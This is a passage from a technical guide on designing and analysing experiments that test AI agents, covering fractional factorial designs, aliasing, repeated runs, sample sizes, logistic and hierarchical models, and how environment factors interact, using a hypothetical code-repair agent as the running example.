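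More repeats would only make the wrong answer more precise. The estimates for B and D are also −40, and the same eight success rates would result if the agent failed whenever A and B were both high, or whenever A and D were. A model with three separate effects of −40 and no interaction fits too, although it predicts an impossible success rate of 130% where A, B and D are all low. Testing one new design point, a short repair with missing information and many files, would help a lot. If the agent usually fails there, the BD interaction is responsible.

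Aliasing can also hide an effect. Suppose either missing information or many files lowers success from 90% to 50%, and adding the other makes no further difference. Suppose also that long repairs lower success by 20 points under all conditions. The BD interaction is then +20 and the effect of A is −20. The estimate for A is their sum, zero, so length appears harmless. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015), a review of designs for finding the factors that matter, calls this cancellation. It uses the term amalgamation when aliased effects add up to a false positive.

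For the repair agent, E = AC is a particularly poor generator. AC, the interaction between length and failing calls, is the one we have most reason to expect, and in this design it would appear as an effect of error messages. Setting D = AB and E = BC instead gives I = ABD = BCE = ACDE. AC is then aliased with no main effect and with only one two-factor interaction, DE. The design still has eight points, and the only extra work is thinking about the likely interactions first.

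### Resolution and projection

The resolution of a fraction is the number of letters in the shortest term, or "word", of its defining relation. It measures how well the design keeps low-order effects apart. Box and Hunter distinguish three main types:

- At resolution III, main effects are clear of one another but have two-factor interactions as aliases. The quarter fraction is an example, since its shortest words are ABD and ACE.
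- At resolution IV, main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliases of each other. Four factors in eight points with D = ABC, so that I = ABCD, have this resolution.
- At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of one another, and the aliases of two-factor interactions involve at least three factors. The half fraction with I = ABCDE has resolution V.

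A resolution IV design is often good enough for choosing factors but not for explaining how they combine. Box and Hunter's worked example runs a four-factor design as two half fractions. In the first half, the column for the interaction of factors 1 and 2 gave −1.6. Combining both halves showed that this interaction was −0.4 and that the other −1.2 came from its alias, the interaction of factors 3 and 4. The main effect of factor 1 hardly changed, at 5.4 in the first half, 5.8 in the second and 5.6 in the two together.

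Resolution also determines what design remains if some factors turn out not to matter. A design of resolution R contains every combination of any R − 1 of its factors, a property known as projection. In the half fraction, any four of the five factors form a complete 16-point factorial, so if error messages have no effect, the experimenter still has a full design for the other four factors. If only A and C matter, each of their four combinations occurs at four points, and the differences in B, D and E between those points do not affect the results. Box and Hunter note that 32 runs can accommodate 16 factors so that any three form a full factorial.

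The quarter fraction guarantees this only for pairs of factors, whose four combinations each occur twice. Eight of the ten possible trios are also complete, but the trio of A, B and D has only four of its eight combinations. Projection also does not reveal which factors matter. In the example of the false length effect, A with B, A with D and B with D each give a complete two-by-two table with one failing cell, and all three tables are equally convincing.

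### Separating aliases with a fold-over

When the results of a small fraction are ambiguous, the experimenter can run a second fraction chosen to resolve the ambiguity. A fold-over repeats the first fraction with every sign reversed, which swaps the easy and hard settings of every factor. In the quarter fraction, D = AB becomes D = −AB, and E = AC becomes E = −AC. The second estimate for A is therefore A − BD − CE.

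In the example, the reversed fraction has the failing combination, B and D both high, only in short repairs. Long repairs now succeed 90% of the time and short ones 50%, so the estimate for A is +40. The average of the two estimates, (−40 + 40)/2 = 0, is the true main effect of A. Half the difference, (−40 − 40)/2 = −40, is the sum of BD and CE. Length is therefore not the cause of the failures, but the results still do not show which of the two interactions is.

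The combined design has 16 points and the defining relation I = BCDE, because ABD and ACE change sign between the two fractions and drop out. It therefore has resolution IV, whereas the half fraction has resolution V with the same number of points. The half fraction is the better start if the experimenter expects to need 16 points. Starting with eight is sensible if there is a good chance that eight will be enough, or if the first results may show that the levels need changing.

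An experimenter can also reverse only one column. Box and Hunter show that this separates that factor's main effect, and all its two-factor interactions, from every other main effect and two-factor interaction. In this quarter fraction, reversing A alone produces the same eight new points as reversing every column, because A is in both three-letter words. Reversing B alone would produce a different set of points and would separate BD from CE.

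With agents, weeks may pass between the two fractions, and the provider may change the model during that time. Each fraction has equal numbers of high and low settings for every factor, so a change that raises all success rates equally cancels out of the estimates. A change that helps only with long repairs does not cancel out, and would be mistaken for evidence about the aliases. Repeating a few of the original points alongside the new ones checks for such changes and requires few extra runs.

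### Screening many factors

A checklist of environment attributes can produce more candidate factors than the experimenter can study in detail. Screening designs are meant to find the few that matter, usually by estimating main effects alone. The smallest regular fractions use every interaction column for a new factor. With A, B and C as the starting factors, setting D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC fits seven factors into eight points, where a full design would need 128. Each main effect is then aliased with three two-factor interactions. Adding a fold-over brings the total to 16 points and separates all seven main effects from those interactions.

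The number of points in designs built this way is always a power of two. Plackett-Burman designs come in other sizes, such as 12, 20 and 24, and can screen up to 11 factors in 12 points or 19 in 20. As at resolution III, their main effects are not aliased with one another, but they are partially aliased with interactions. Woods and Lewis explain that in the 12-point design for 11 factors, each main effect contains one third of each of the 45 two-factor interactions that do not involve it, with a plus or minus sign. A single interaction of −40 points would shift nine main effects by about 13 points each, some up and some down. In a 16-point regular fraction, it would shift at most one main effect, by the full 40 points.

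Which design is worse depends on how the results will be used. The regular fraction may get one main effect badly wrong, while the Plackett-Burman design gets nine slightly wrong and can make several harmless factors look moderately important. But because the Plackett-Burman design doesn't completely merge any interaction with a main effect, an analyst can sometimes identify a large interaction by comparing models with and without it. This works only if few interactions are large, and noisy pass-or-fail results make it harder.

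A newer alternative, the definitive screening design, includes the fold-over from the start. For six factors it has 13 points: six mirrored pairs and one point at the centre. In each pair, one factor is at a middle level and the others are at their extremes, and the second point reverses the signs of the first. Main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, though the interactions are partly aliased with each other. Because they need a middle level, these designs best suit numerical factors such as length and failure rate, and are awkward for a two-level factor such as whether information is missing.

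With dozens of candidate factors, the experimenter can also move groups of them up and down together, then split only the groups that have an effect. The idea began with pooled blood tests, in which a laboratory tests individual samples only if the pool is positive. The difficulty presets in Berseth's *Agentick* amount to a single group with no second stage to split it. Grouping works best if every factor in a group is expected to act in the same direction, since opposite effects would cancel.

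### When the assumptions hold

All these savings depend on assumptions about the agent and its environment. One is effect sparsity, which means that only a few of the factors or effects are large. Another is hierarchy, which means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions larger than higher-order ones. Box and Hunter justify hierarchy by smoothness when factors are numerical, and by some similarity in behavior between the two versions when factors are categorical. They recommend holding the assumption tentatively and checking it as evidence comes in.

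Screening by main effects alone also assumes heredity, meaning that important interactions occur only among factors with large main effects. Woods and Lewis cite evidence, particularly from industrial experiments, that this assumption can fail. A factor that worsens results in one setting and improves them in another may have a main effect near zero, and a screening experiment would then discard it.

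Sanchez and colleagues report a rule of thumb that two-factor interactions are at most about a third as large as main effects, three-factor interactions are at most about a third as large as two-factor ones, and so on. They doubt that the rule holds for simulations of complex systems, and expect stronger interactions in a supply chain or a relief operation than in growing potatoes. They advise checking at least the two-factor interactions.

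The doubt seems justified for agents. In the sign table at the start of this section, AC is −30 while A is −40 and C is −35, so the interaction is more than twice as large as the rule allows. Those figures are invented, but the real bearing experiment at SKF broke the rule by more, with main effects of 43 and 45 and an interaction of 40. Whenever a system can tolerate one problem but not two, the interaction will be about as large as the main effects. Failures that require three or more hard conditions at once are an even bigger problem for a fractional design, which may not include the failing combination at all.

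A resolution III design is therefore a risky basis for conclusions about an agent, though it can be useful as a first look. A resolution V design is much safer because two-factor interactions can be any size, and only interactions among three or more factors need to be small.

### A full design and its half on the same simulation

In *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design*, Yeremi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) compared a full factorial with a half fraction. They simulated clouds of star-forming gas, varying four factors at two levels each: turbulence strength (set by an input Mach number), magnetic field, initial velocity pattern and temperature. They ran all 16 combinations once and used three statistical measures of how far each simulated observation differed from a baseline. They then repeated the analysis with only eight of the runs, a half fraction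 of resolution IV.

The full design gave estimates of 15 effects, and the half fraction gave only seven. Four of the seven were main effects, each aliased with a three-factor interaction. The other three each combined two two-factor interactions. For example, the interaction between turbulence and magnetic field could not be separated from the one between velocity pattern and temperature. The significant effects had the same signs and relative sizes in both analyses, but they were less clearly significant in the half fraction, especially on one of the three measures.

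This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The eight runs were a subset of the 16, so some agreement was inevitable. Yeremi and colleagues also resolved the three ambiguous pairs by assuming that the velocity pattern had no effect. They justified this partly with the results of the full design, which someone running only the fraction would not have. Their outcome was also continuous, and a pass-or-fail outcome would have given less information per run.

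The half fraction still compares well with changing one factor at a time, which would have taken five runs instead of eight. Those five runs alone suggested that the measures responded to the magnetic field. In the full design, the field had no significant main effect on any measure, but it interacted with turbulence on two of them, which the five runs could not have detected.

### If a design point is lost

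Sometimes a combination is unsolvable, or the simulator fails at one point and the experimenter cannot rerun it. Suppose point 4 in the first table of this section, a long repair with missing information and reliable tools, has no result. The columns for the remaining seven points are no longer orthogonal. Pashley and Bind, who study data in which some combinations never occur, suggest choosing a balanced subset for each effect.

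One half fraction for estimating A uses points 2, 3, 5 and 8. It estimates A + BC, which is −35 in the example. Another uses points 1, 2, 7 and 8, where B and C are either both low or both high. It estimates A + ABC, which is −30. Pashley and Bind prefer the second kind because three-factor interactions are usually smaller than two-factor ones. Here the first estimate is slightly closer to the true value of −40 because ABC is larger than BC, an exception to the hierarchy principle.

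### Choosing a design

For agents, a fraction often saves less than the number of points suggests. Suppose the repair agent can be run 160 times. A half fraction with ten runs at each of 16 points and a full factorial with five runs at each of 32 points estimate the main effects with roughly equal precision, because every run contributes to every estimate in both designs. The full factorial also avoids aliasing with the same number of runs. If a program generates the environments and changing a setting is easy, there is little reason to prefer the half fraction.

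Fractional designs are more useful when someone has to build or check each environment by hand, or when there are too many factors to run every combination even once. Even then, computing power allows designs far larger than those of field trials. Sanchez and colleagues describe a design that covers 100 factors in 32,768 points, enough to estimate every main effect and two-factor interaction. At one second per run, a single pass takes less than nine and a half hours. An agent that needs ten minutes and a paid model for each run would take more than seven months to complete the same pass one run at a time, and every run would cost money. For most agents, screening the factors first is more realistic.

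The table matches common purposes to designs. It counts design points, and pass-or-fail outcomes usually need several runs at each.

| Factors | Purpose | Design | Design points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Estimate every effect | Full factorial | 8 |
| 4 | Estimate main effects clear of two-factor interactions | Half fraction, D = ABC (resolution IV) | 8 |
| 5 | Take a first look, with few interactions expected | Quarter fraction, D = AB and E = BC (resolution III) | 8 |
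| 5 | Estimate main effects and all two-factor interactions | Half fraction, E = ABCD (resolution V) | 16 |
| 5 | Estimate every effect, including high-order interactions | Full factorial | 32 |
| 7 | Screen for large main effects | One-sixteenth fraction (resolution III) | 8 |
| 7 | Estimate main effects clear of two-factor interactions | The same fraction with its fold-over (resolution IV) | 16 |
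| 10 | Estimate main effects and all two-factor interactions | One-eighth fraction (resolution V) | 128 |
| 11 | Screen for large main effects | Plackett-Burman | 12 |
| 16 | Find up to three important factors and how they combine | Resolution IV fraction | 32 |
| 100 | Estimate main effects and all two-factor interactions | Resolution V fraction | 32,768 |

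## Repeats, sample size and the analysis of pass-or-fail results

A design lists the combinations to test, but not how many runs each one needs or what should change between runs. A single run is a poor guide to how an agent performs. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran a coding agent five times in each of 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some of the five runs but not in others. They concluded that about five runs of each configuration are needed to compare configurations reliably. Five runs still give only a rough estimate of the success probability in any one configuration. An agent that passes three of five may have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

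### What each kind of repeat measures

Three things can differ between two runs at the same design point. The language model generates text partly at random, so the agent may follow a different plan. The environment also has randomness, which determines which tool calls fail in the repair task. A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, fixes the environment's random draws, and the experimenter can reuse or change it. Finally, the task may differ, and one fault can be harder to repair than another even if both repairs take the same number of steps.

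Repeating a run with the same fault and the same seed measures how consistently the agent acts in identical circumstances. If the seed changes between runs, the results also reflect random variation in the environment. If the fault changes, they also reflect differences in difficulty. An experimenter who tests only one fault cannot tell whether the result applies to any other.

Differences between tasks are often the largest of the three. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance, so differences between tasks made up about 66%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the between-task share, called the intraclass correlation, to measure how consistent an agent is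 on a given set of tasks. When this share is high, running a new task is usually more informative than repeating an old one.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the error of an average pass rate over M tasks with r runs each. Its variance is

τ²/M + s²/(Mr),

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and s² is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In their simulated example, 20 tasks had true success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each had 20 runs. The standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, and that figure kept falling as they added runs, although there were still only 20 tasks.

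The 128 coding tasks show that the simple formula can be wrong in either direction. Each session had four runs per task, 512 in all, and the agent solved about 19.5% of them. The simple formula treats all the runs as independent with the same success probability, which gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. For a rerun of the same 128 tasks, the standard error is about 1.0, because most tasks nearly always end the same way. For a new set of 128 similar tasks, the formula above gives about 3.0.

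NIST's *New Report* (2026), which announces the publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An operator who wants to know whether an agent can repair new faults needs generalized accuracy, which has a larger error. No formula corrects for a biased choice of tasks, however. If all the test faults are typing errors, the result will not apply to faults in program logic.

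### How many runs a main effect needs

In a balanced two-level design with N runs, a main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each. If the runs are independent and the success probability is about p everywhere, its standard error is

2√(p(1 − p)/N).

At p = 0.5, the standard error of a main effect is 7.9 percentage points in a half fraction with 16 design points and ten runs at each. With 100 runs at each point, it is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the smaller experiment estimates a main effect to within about 15 points. The next table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level.

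| True main effect | Total runs | Runs at each of 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 200 | 12 or 13 |
| 10 points | about 780 | 49 |
| 5 points | about 3,140 | 196 |

The same figures apply to two-factor interactions. Estimating the effect of A when C is high uses only half the runs, so the error is larger, at 11.2 points in the smaller experiment.

If success probabilities differ between design points, the standard error depends on the average of p(1 − p) over those points. In the earlier table of four, with rates of 90, 90, 90 and 10%, p(1 − p) is 0.09 in every cell, so the standard error with 160 runs is 4.7 percentage points. Using the overall pass rate of 70% in the formula would give 7.2.

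Differences between tasks also add error, because a factor may affect some faults more than others. Suppose the experimenter runs each of ten faults once at every design point, and the effect of length varies between faults with a standard deviation of 20 points. This variation adds an error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, and raises the total from 7.9 to about 10. Running the same ten faults ten times each at every point lowers the total only to 6.8, while the simple formula gives 2.5. Using 100 faults once each at every point, which also takes 1,600 runs, lowers it to 3.2.

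An easy way to include both kinds of error is to calculate the effect separately for each fault, average the results, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of faults to get the standard error. This method needs a reasonable number of faults. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report any statistics for a sample smaller than 15, so it would report none for ten faults, however many times the agent ran each one.

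### Blocks, shared seeds and run order

The calculation above depends on running the same faults, which statisticians call blocks, at both levels of every factor. Suppose instead that the short repairs use one set of ten faults and the long repairs another, and that success probability varies between faults with a standard deviation of 30 points. Chance differences between the two sets would then add an error of about 13 points to the estimated effect of length.

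Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a language model on the same 104 banking tasks. The original passed 47.9% of runs and a version with further training passed 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. If each version had run a separate set of tasks, the 14.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. With shared tasks, they report an error of 1.2 points. Sharing tasks makes the comparison on these 104 tasks much more precise, but a new set of banking tasks might well give a different gap, since the version with further training had a lower pass rate than the original on 28 of them.

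The experimenter can block on seeds as well. If the simulator uses the same seed with full and bare error messages, the agent faces the same pattern of tool failures in both conditions. This also works when the failure rate is a factor. For each call, the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the call fails if the number is below the set rate. Every call that fails at 10% then also fails at 30%. If the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be with separate seeds, the same reduction as from doubling the runs.

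The pairing weakens as a run goes on, because once the agent reacts differently to a bare message, its seventh call may have a different purpose from the seventh call in the other condition. Attaching each draw to a particular file or step, where possible, keeps the two runs comparable for longer. Sharing seeds also makes the overall average less precise, because an unlucky seed lowers the results at every design point. A single shared seed would make every conclusion depend on one pattern of failures, so the experimenter should use many seeds and run each one at every design point.

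Dividing the experiment into passes protects against unannounced model updates better than a single random order does. With ten repeats of 16 points, the agent makes ten passes, each running all 16 points in a new random order. A model update between passes then affects all the points about equally. The analysis can include the pass as another source of variation, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes doing the same for day-to-day deviations in defense tests.

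### Logistic regression and odds ratios

Averages and differences are enough for a balanced design with few factors. For numerical factors, unequal numbers of runs or differences between tasks, the usual tool is logistic regression. It models the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, so its predictions always stay between 0 and 100%. For length (A) and failing calls (C), each coded −1 or +1, the model is

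log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C + β₃AC.

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a success probability of 90% means odds of 9 and one of 10% means odds of 1/9. The logarithms of these odds are +2.2 and −2.2. Fitting the model to the table of four gives 1.1 for β₀ and −1.1 for each of the other three coefficients.

An odds ratio is the factor by which a change in conditions multiplies the odds. The low and high levels are two coded units apart, so when few calls fail (C = −1), lengthening the repair changes the log-odds by 2(β₁ − β₃) = 0, an odds ratio of 1. When many calls fail (C = +1), it changes the log-odds by 2(β₁ + β₃) = −4.4, an odds ratio of 1/81, and the odds fall from 9 to 1/9. The interaction on this scale is the ratio of the two odds ratios, also 1/81. With 40 runs in each cell, its 95% interval is about 1/10 to 1/640, so the interaction is almost certainly real but its size is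 very uncertain.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Halving the odds lowers a success probability of 90% to 82%, one of 50% to 33%, and one of 10% to about 5%. It is better to report the predicted success probabilities next to the coefficients.

Ignoring differences between tasks distorts odds ratios even when every fault occurs equally often in every condition. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and long repairs lower the success rate from 90% to 50% on the easy faults and from 50% to 10% on the hard ones. The odds ratio is 1/9 for each group. When the groups are combined, success falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds ratio is about 1/5.4. Success falls by 40 percentage points in all three comparisons.

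A half fraction with five factors has 16 design points, and a model with all the main effects and two-factor interactions has 16 coefficients, so the model fits the observed pass rates exactly. Repeats still provide an estimate of random error, but the results can't be used to check whether the model is wrong.

### When every run at a level fails

Suppose the agent passes 30 of 40 runs with reliable tools and none of 40 when 15% of calls fail. The best-fitting success probability for the second condition is zero, which has log-odds of minus infinity. Making the coefficient for C more negative therefore always fits the data slightly better, a problem statisticians call separation. Software often stops at an arbitrary large number, with a standard error so big that the strongest effect in the experiment looks insignificant.

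This happens easily in small experiments. With ten runs in each of the four cells, a cell with a true pass rate of 90% has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The chance that at least one of the four cells has only passes or only failures is about 82%. In the model with an interaction, a single such cell makes every coefficient infinite.

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed a remedy that adds a penalty to the likelihood, the quantity that logistic regression maximizes. The penalty becomes severe as a predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. When the model has one coefficient per cell, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a pass and half a failure to each cell. Zero passes in ten runs becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%, and nine passes becomes 9.5 out of 11, or 86%. The odds ratio between the two cells is about 1/133, a large but finite effect.

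A second remedy is a weakly informative prior, a probability distribution for each coefficient that treats enormous effects as unlikely before any data are collected. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses normal distributions centered on zero, several of them with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. For a factor coded −1 and +1, that puts 95% of the prior on odds ratios between about 1/50 and 50. The coefficients of −1.1 in the repair example are well within this range. But when a condition produces only failures, the data can't determine how large the effect is, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The experimenter should try two or three priors and report how much the estimate changes.

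Even with either remedy, ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no passes in ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 26%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every run fails, which is badly misleading.

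How much this matters depends on which boundary the experimenter wants to locate. Ten failures in a row are strong evidence that a point is on the failing side of a 50% boundary, since an agent with a 50% chance of success would fail all ten runs only about once in 1,000 sets of ten. But ten passes are not enough to place a point inside a 90% boundary, because an agent with a 75% chance of success would pass all ten about 6% of the time. It takes 29 passes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at least 90%.

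### Pooling tasks and agents in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model is a compromise between analysing each fault separately, which gives very noisy estimates when there are few runs, and combining all the faults, which hides their differences. It gives each fault its own success rate, and its own response to length if there are enough data, but assumes that these values come from a common distribution, which it also estimates. If a fault has few runs, data from the other faults pull its estimate towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The same method works for several agents, with each agent's coefficients drawn from a common distribution.

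Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require tools. They tested two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort and repeated each task ten times, for 11,650 runs in total. On most tasks, the models passed either every attempt or none. An ordinary binomial model fits such data poorly, even when it lets the average success rate differ between tasks. A beta-binomial model, which allows success probabilities to cluster near 0 and 1, predicted the results better.

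The shape of the distribution of success rates across tasks affects the conclusions about individual tasks. For a fault that the agent failed ten times out of ten, the pooled estimate of its success rate is 14% if success rates tend to lie in the middle of the range, as in a Beta(2, 2) distribution. The estimate is 4.5% if they cluster near 0% and 100%, as in Beta(½, ½).

The statistical model also let the effect of reasoning effort differ by language model and by task difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. A single average would have hidden this difference. Both language models are now old, so the example is more useful for its method than its results.

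Their rule for treating two models as equally good is less convincing, because it only requires one model's interval to lie entirely within the other's. With few runs, intervals are wide, and one may contain the other even when the true rates differ by 20 points. An interval for the difference between the two rates would be safer, along with a statement of how small a difference must be to count as none.

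*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with simpler ways to calculate uncertainty, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agentic benchmark, changing the amount of data shifted the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This is evidence that the hierarchical estimates are more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because a prior holds estimates steady whether or not they are right. The comparison also uses the HiBayES software, so it is not independent support for the method.

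NIST recommends a similar approach, generalized linear mixed models, as one promising option, and illustrates it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more between questions. NIST also found that question authors' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. An experimenter who wants to balance faults by difficulty should therefore estimate difficulty from pilot runs rather than from the author's opinion.

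Hierarchical models need enough tasks to estimate how much tasks vary. With only four or five faults, the estimate of that variation comes largely from the prior. Pooling agents carries a similar risk, since a model fitted to twenty ordinary agents will pull its estimate for an unusual new agent towards theirs until the new agent has enough runs to show that it is different. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package fits these models directly to runs logged with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

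### Unequal numbers of runs

Standard factorial designs use the same number of runs at every chosen point. This is efficient when all runs are equally informative, but pass-or-fail runs differ in how informative they are. In logistic regression, the information from a run with success probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one run at 50% gives about as much information as 25 runs at 99%.

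In *Optimal Designs for 2ᵏ Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, Yang, Mandal and Majumdar (2011) looked for D-optimal designs, which minimize the joint uncertainty about all the coefficients. In simulations with three factors, no interactions and coefficients between −0.3 and 0.3, one of the two regular half fractions was the best choice of four points in about 90% of cases. With large effects, the share fell below 2%, and the regular fractions were typically less than a third as efficient as the best four points.

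The second result is somewhat extreme because the simulations with large effects also allowed a very wide range of average log-odds, so in many cases nearly all the points had success rates close to 0 or 100%. Using a pilot to choose sensible levels avoids most such cases. The best four points also depend on the coefficients, which the experiment is meant to estimate. When Yang and colleagues averaged the information over the range of possible coefficients first, the regular fractions were again the best half fractions in all five simulated settings.

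Knowing the direction of the effects helps more. In one example, three factors all push the outcome the same way by an unknown amount. The best design for this case leaves out the two corners where every factor is low or every factor is high, and divides the runs equally among the other six. A full factorial with equal runs is still about 94% as efficient. The gain was larger in a real experiment on removing odor from plastics made with algae, which had four factors and five runs at each of eight design points. With the same 40 runs, a design based on the expected directions of three factors would have given on average about 67% of the information of an ideal design, compared with 48% for the design the engineers used.

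Yang and colleagues recommend equal runs when the directions of the effects are unknown, and their alternative when the directions are known. For agents the directions usually are known, since failing tools and missing information rarely help. Dropping the hard corner of the repair experiment would still be a mistake, because their calculations assume no interactions, and the combination of several hard conditions is where an interaction between them would appear. A sensible compromise is to keep every point in the design and shift some runs from points with nearly certain outcomes to points with mixed ones.

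### Are an agent's runs independent and stable?

All this arithmetic treats the runs at a design point as independent trials with a fixed success probability for each fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions of this kind behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight. In particular, an agent that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has modified it. The paper also argues that variation measured on single outputs behaves differently in a chain of steps, where each output becomes the next input.

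Errors that carry over from one step to the next are a serious problem for anyone who counts steps as trials. If an agent misreads the fault at step two and makes ten more mistakes as a result, they should all count as one failure. Counting whole runs avoids this problem, because a run's probability of success already includes the effects of early mistakes on later steps. However, a run of twelve steps then yields only one observation.

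Memory is harder to deal with. The experimenter can make the runs close to independent by starting each one with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the repository. But if the operator's agent will keep its memory in service, the experiment tests a different agent. One solution is to make memory a factor, with levels such as no earlier repairs and fifty earlier repairs. The experimenter saves the agent's state after fifty repairs and restores it before each run at that level. The experimenter needs several separately built memories, because a single one might contain an unusually helpful note or a damaging mistake. Each memory is then a block, just as each fault is.

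Repeating runs later can detect at least some changes over time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the same agent repeated the 128 tasks in a second session and succeeded in 97 of 512 runs, compared with 103 in the first session, a difference well within the expected variation. Few experiments can check for changes as precisely. If an experiment makes 40 runs at a reference point at the start and 40 at the end, and the success probability is near 50%, the difference in success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points if the runs are independent, so a fall of 10 points would probably go unnoticed.

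Richard and colleagues think that testing can still support narrow claims, including claims about measured variation between runs, provided that the evidence has an expiry date. For an environment experiment, that means reporting the dates and the model version with every estimated success probability, and rerunning some of the design points whenever the agent or its memory has changed substantially.

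## Measuring how environment factors interact

When two factors each hurt the agent's performance, the experimenter needs a rule for predicting their combined effect before calling the actual result an interaction. Suppose the repair agent succeeds 90% of the time in the easy setting, 50% of the time with many irrelevant files, and 60% of the time with bare error messages. At least four rules give a reasonable prediction of its success rate when both problems are present.

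| Rule | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Losses add | 90 − 40 − 30 | 20% |
| Success ratios multiply | 90 × (50/90) × (60/90) | 33% |
| Log-odds add | odds of 1 × 1.5/9 = 1/6 | 14% |
| Only the harder factor matters | the lower of 50 and 60 | 50% |

The log-odds calculation can work with odds directly, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The odds for the three known success rates are 9, 1 and 1.5. Each rule gives the result to expect if the factors do not interact, which serves as the null hypothesis.

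Now suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time when it faces both factors. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for the interaction on each of three scales, where p₀₀ is the success rate at baseline, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one factor, and p₁₁ is the rate with both. The difference p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ is +5 points, which is twice the interaction as Yates defined it. The ratio p₁₁p₀₀/(p₁₀p₀₁) is 0.75, and the same ratio calculated with odds is 2. So the agent does better than we would expect if the losses added or the changes in log-odds added, and worse than we would expect if the success ratios multiplied or only the harder factor mattered.

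More data would not remove this disagreement. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if both factors affect the outcome, an interaction has to appear on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both. The ratio scale also gives different answers for successes and failures. The failure rates here are 10, 50 and 40%, and multiplying their ratios would predict that the agent fails 200% of the time. Odds avoid this problem because swapping success and failure only inverts them.

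The choice of rule matters less when the effects are small. If each factor alone lowers success from 90% to 88%, the first three rules all predict about 86% and the harder-factor rule predicts 88%.

### The process behind each rule

Each rule describes a different way for an agent to fail. Suppose there are 100 faults, and under any given conditions the agent either always or never repairs each one. It repairs 90 in the easy setting. It fails on 40 of those 90 when there are many irrelevant files, and on 30 of them when error messages are bare.

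If the 40 and the 30 are entirely different faults, 20 survive and the losses add. In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) discuss the same rules for animals and plants exposed to two harmful conditions. They note that simple addition requires individuals sensitive to one condition to be insensitive to the other, and they know of no evidence for this pattern. The pattern seems just as unlikely for agents, since a fault that is hard in one way is often hard in others.

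If the two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, about 13 faults are in both and 33 survive. This is the multiplication rule, and it fits a task with independent stages. For example, the agent might first have to find the right file, which irrelevant files make harder, and then diagnose the fault, which bare messages make harder. Its chance of passing both stages is the product of its chances at each.

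If the 30 are all among the 40, then 50 survive and only the harder factor matters. That would happen with a single bottleneck, such as searching the repository. Both problems might make the agent fail only on faults that require a search, and bare messages might cause no further failures when irrelevant files already make the search fail.

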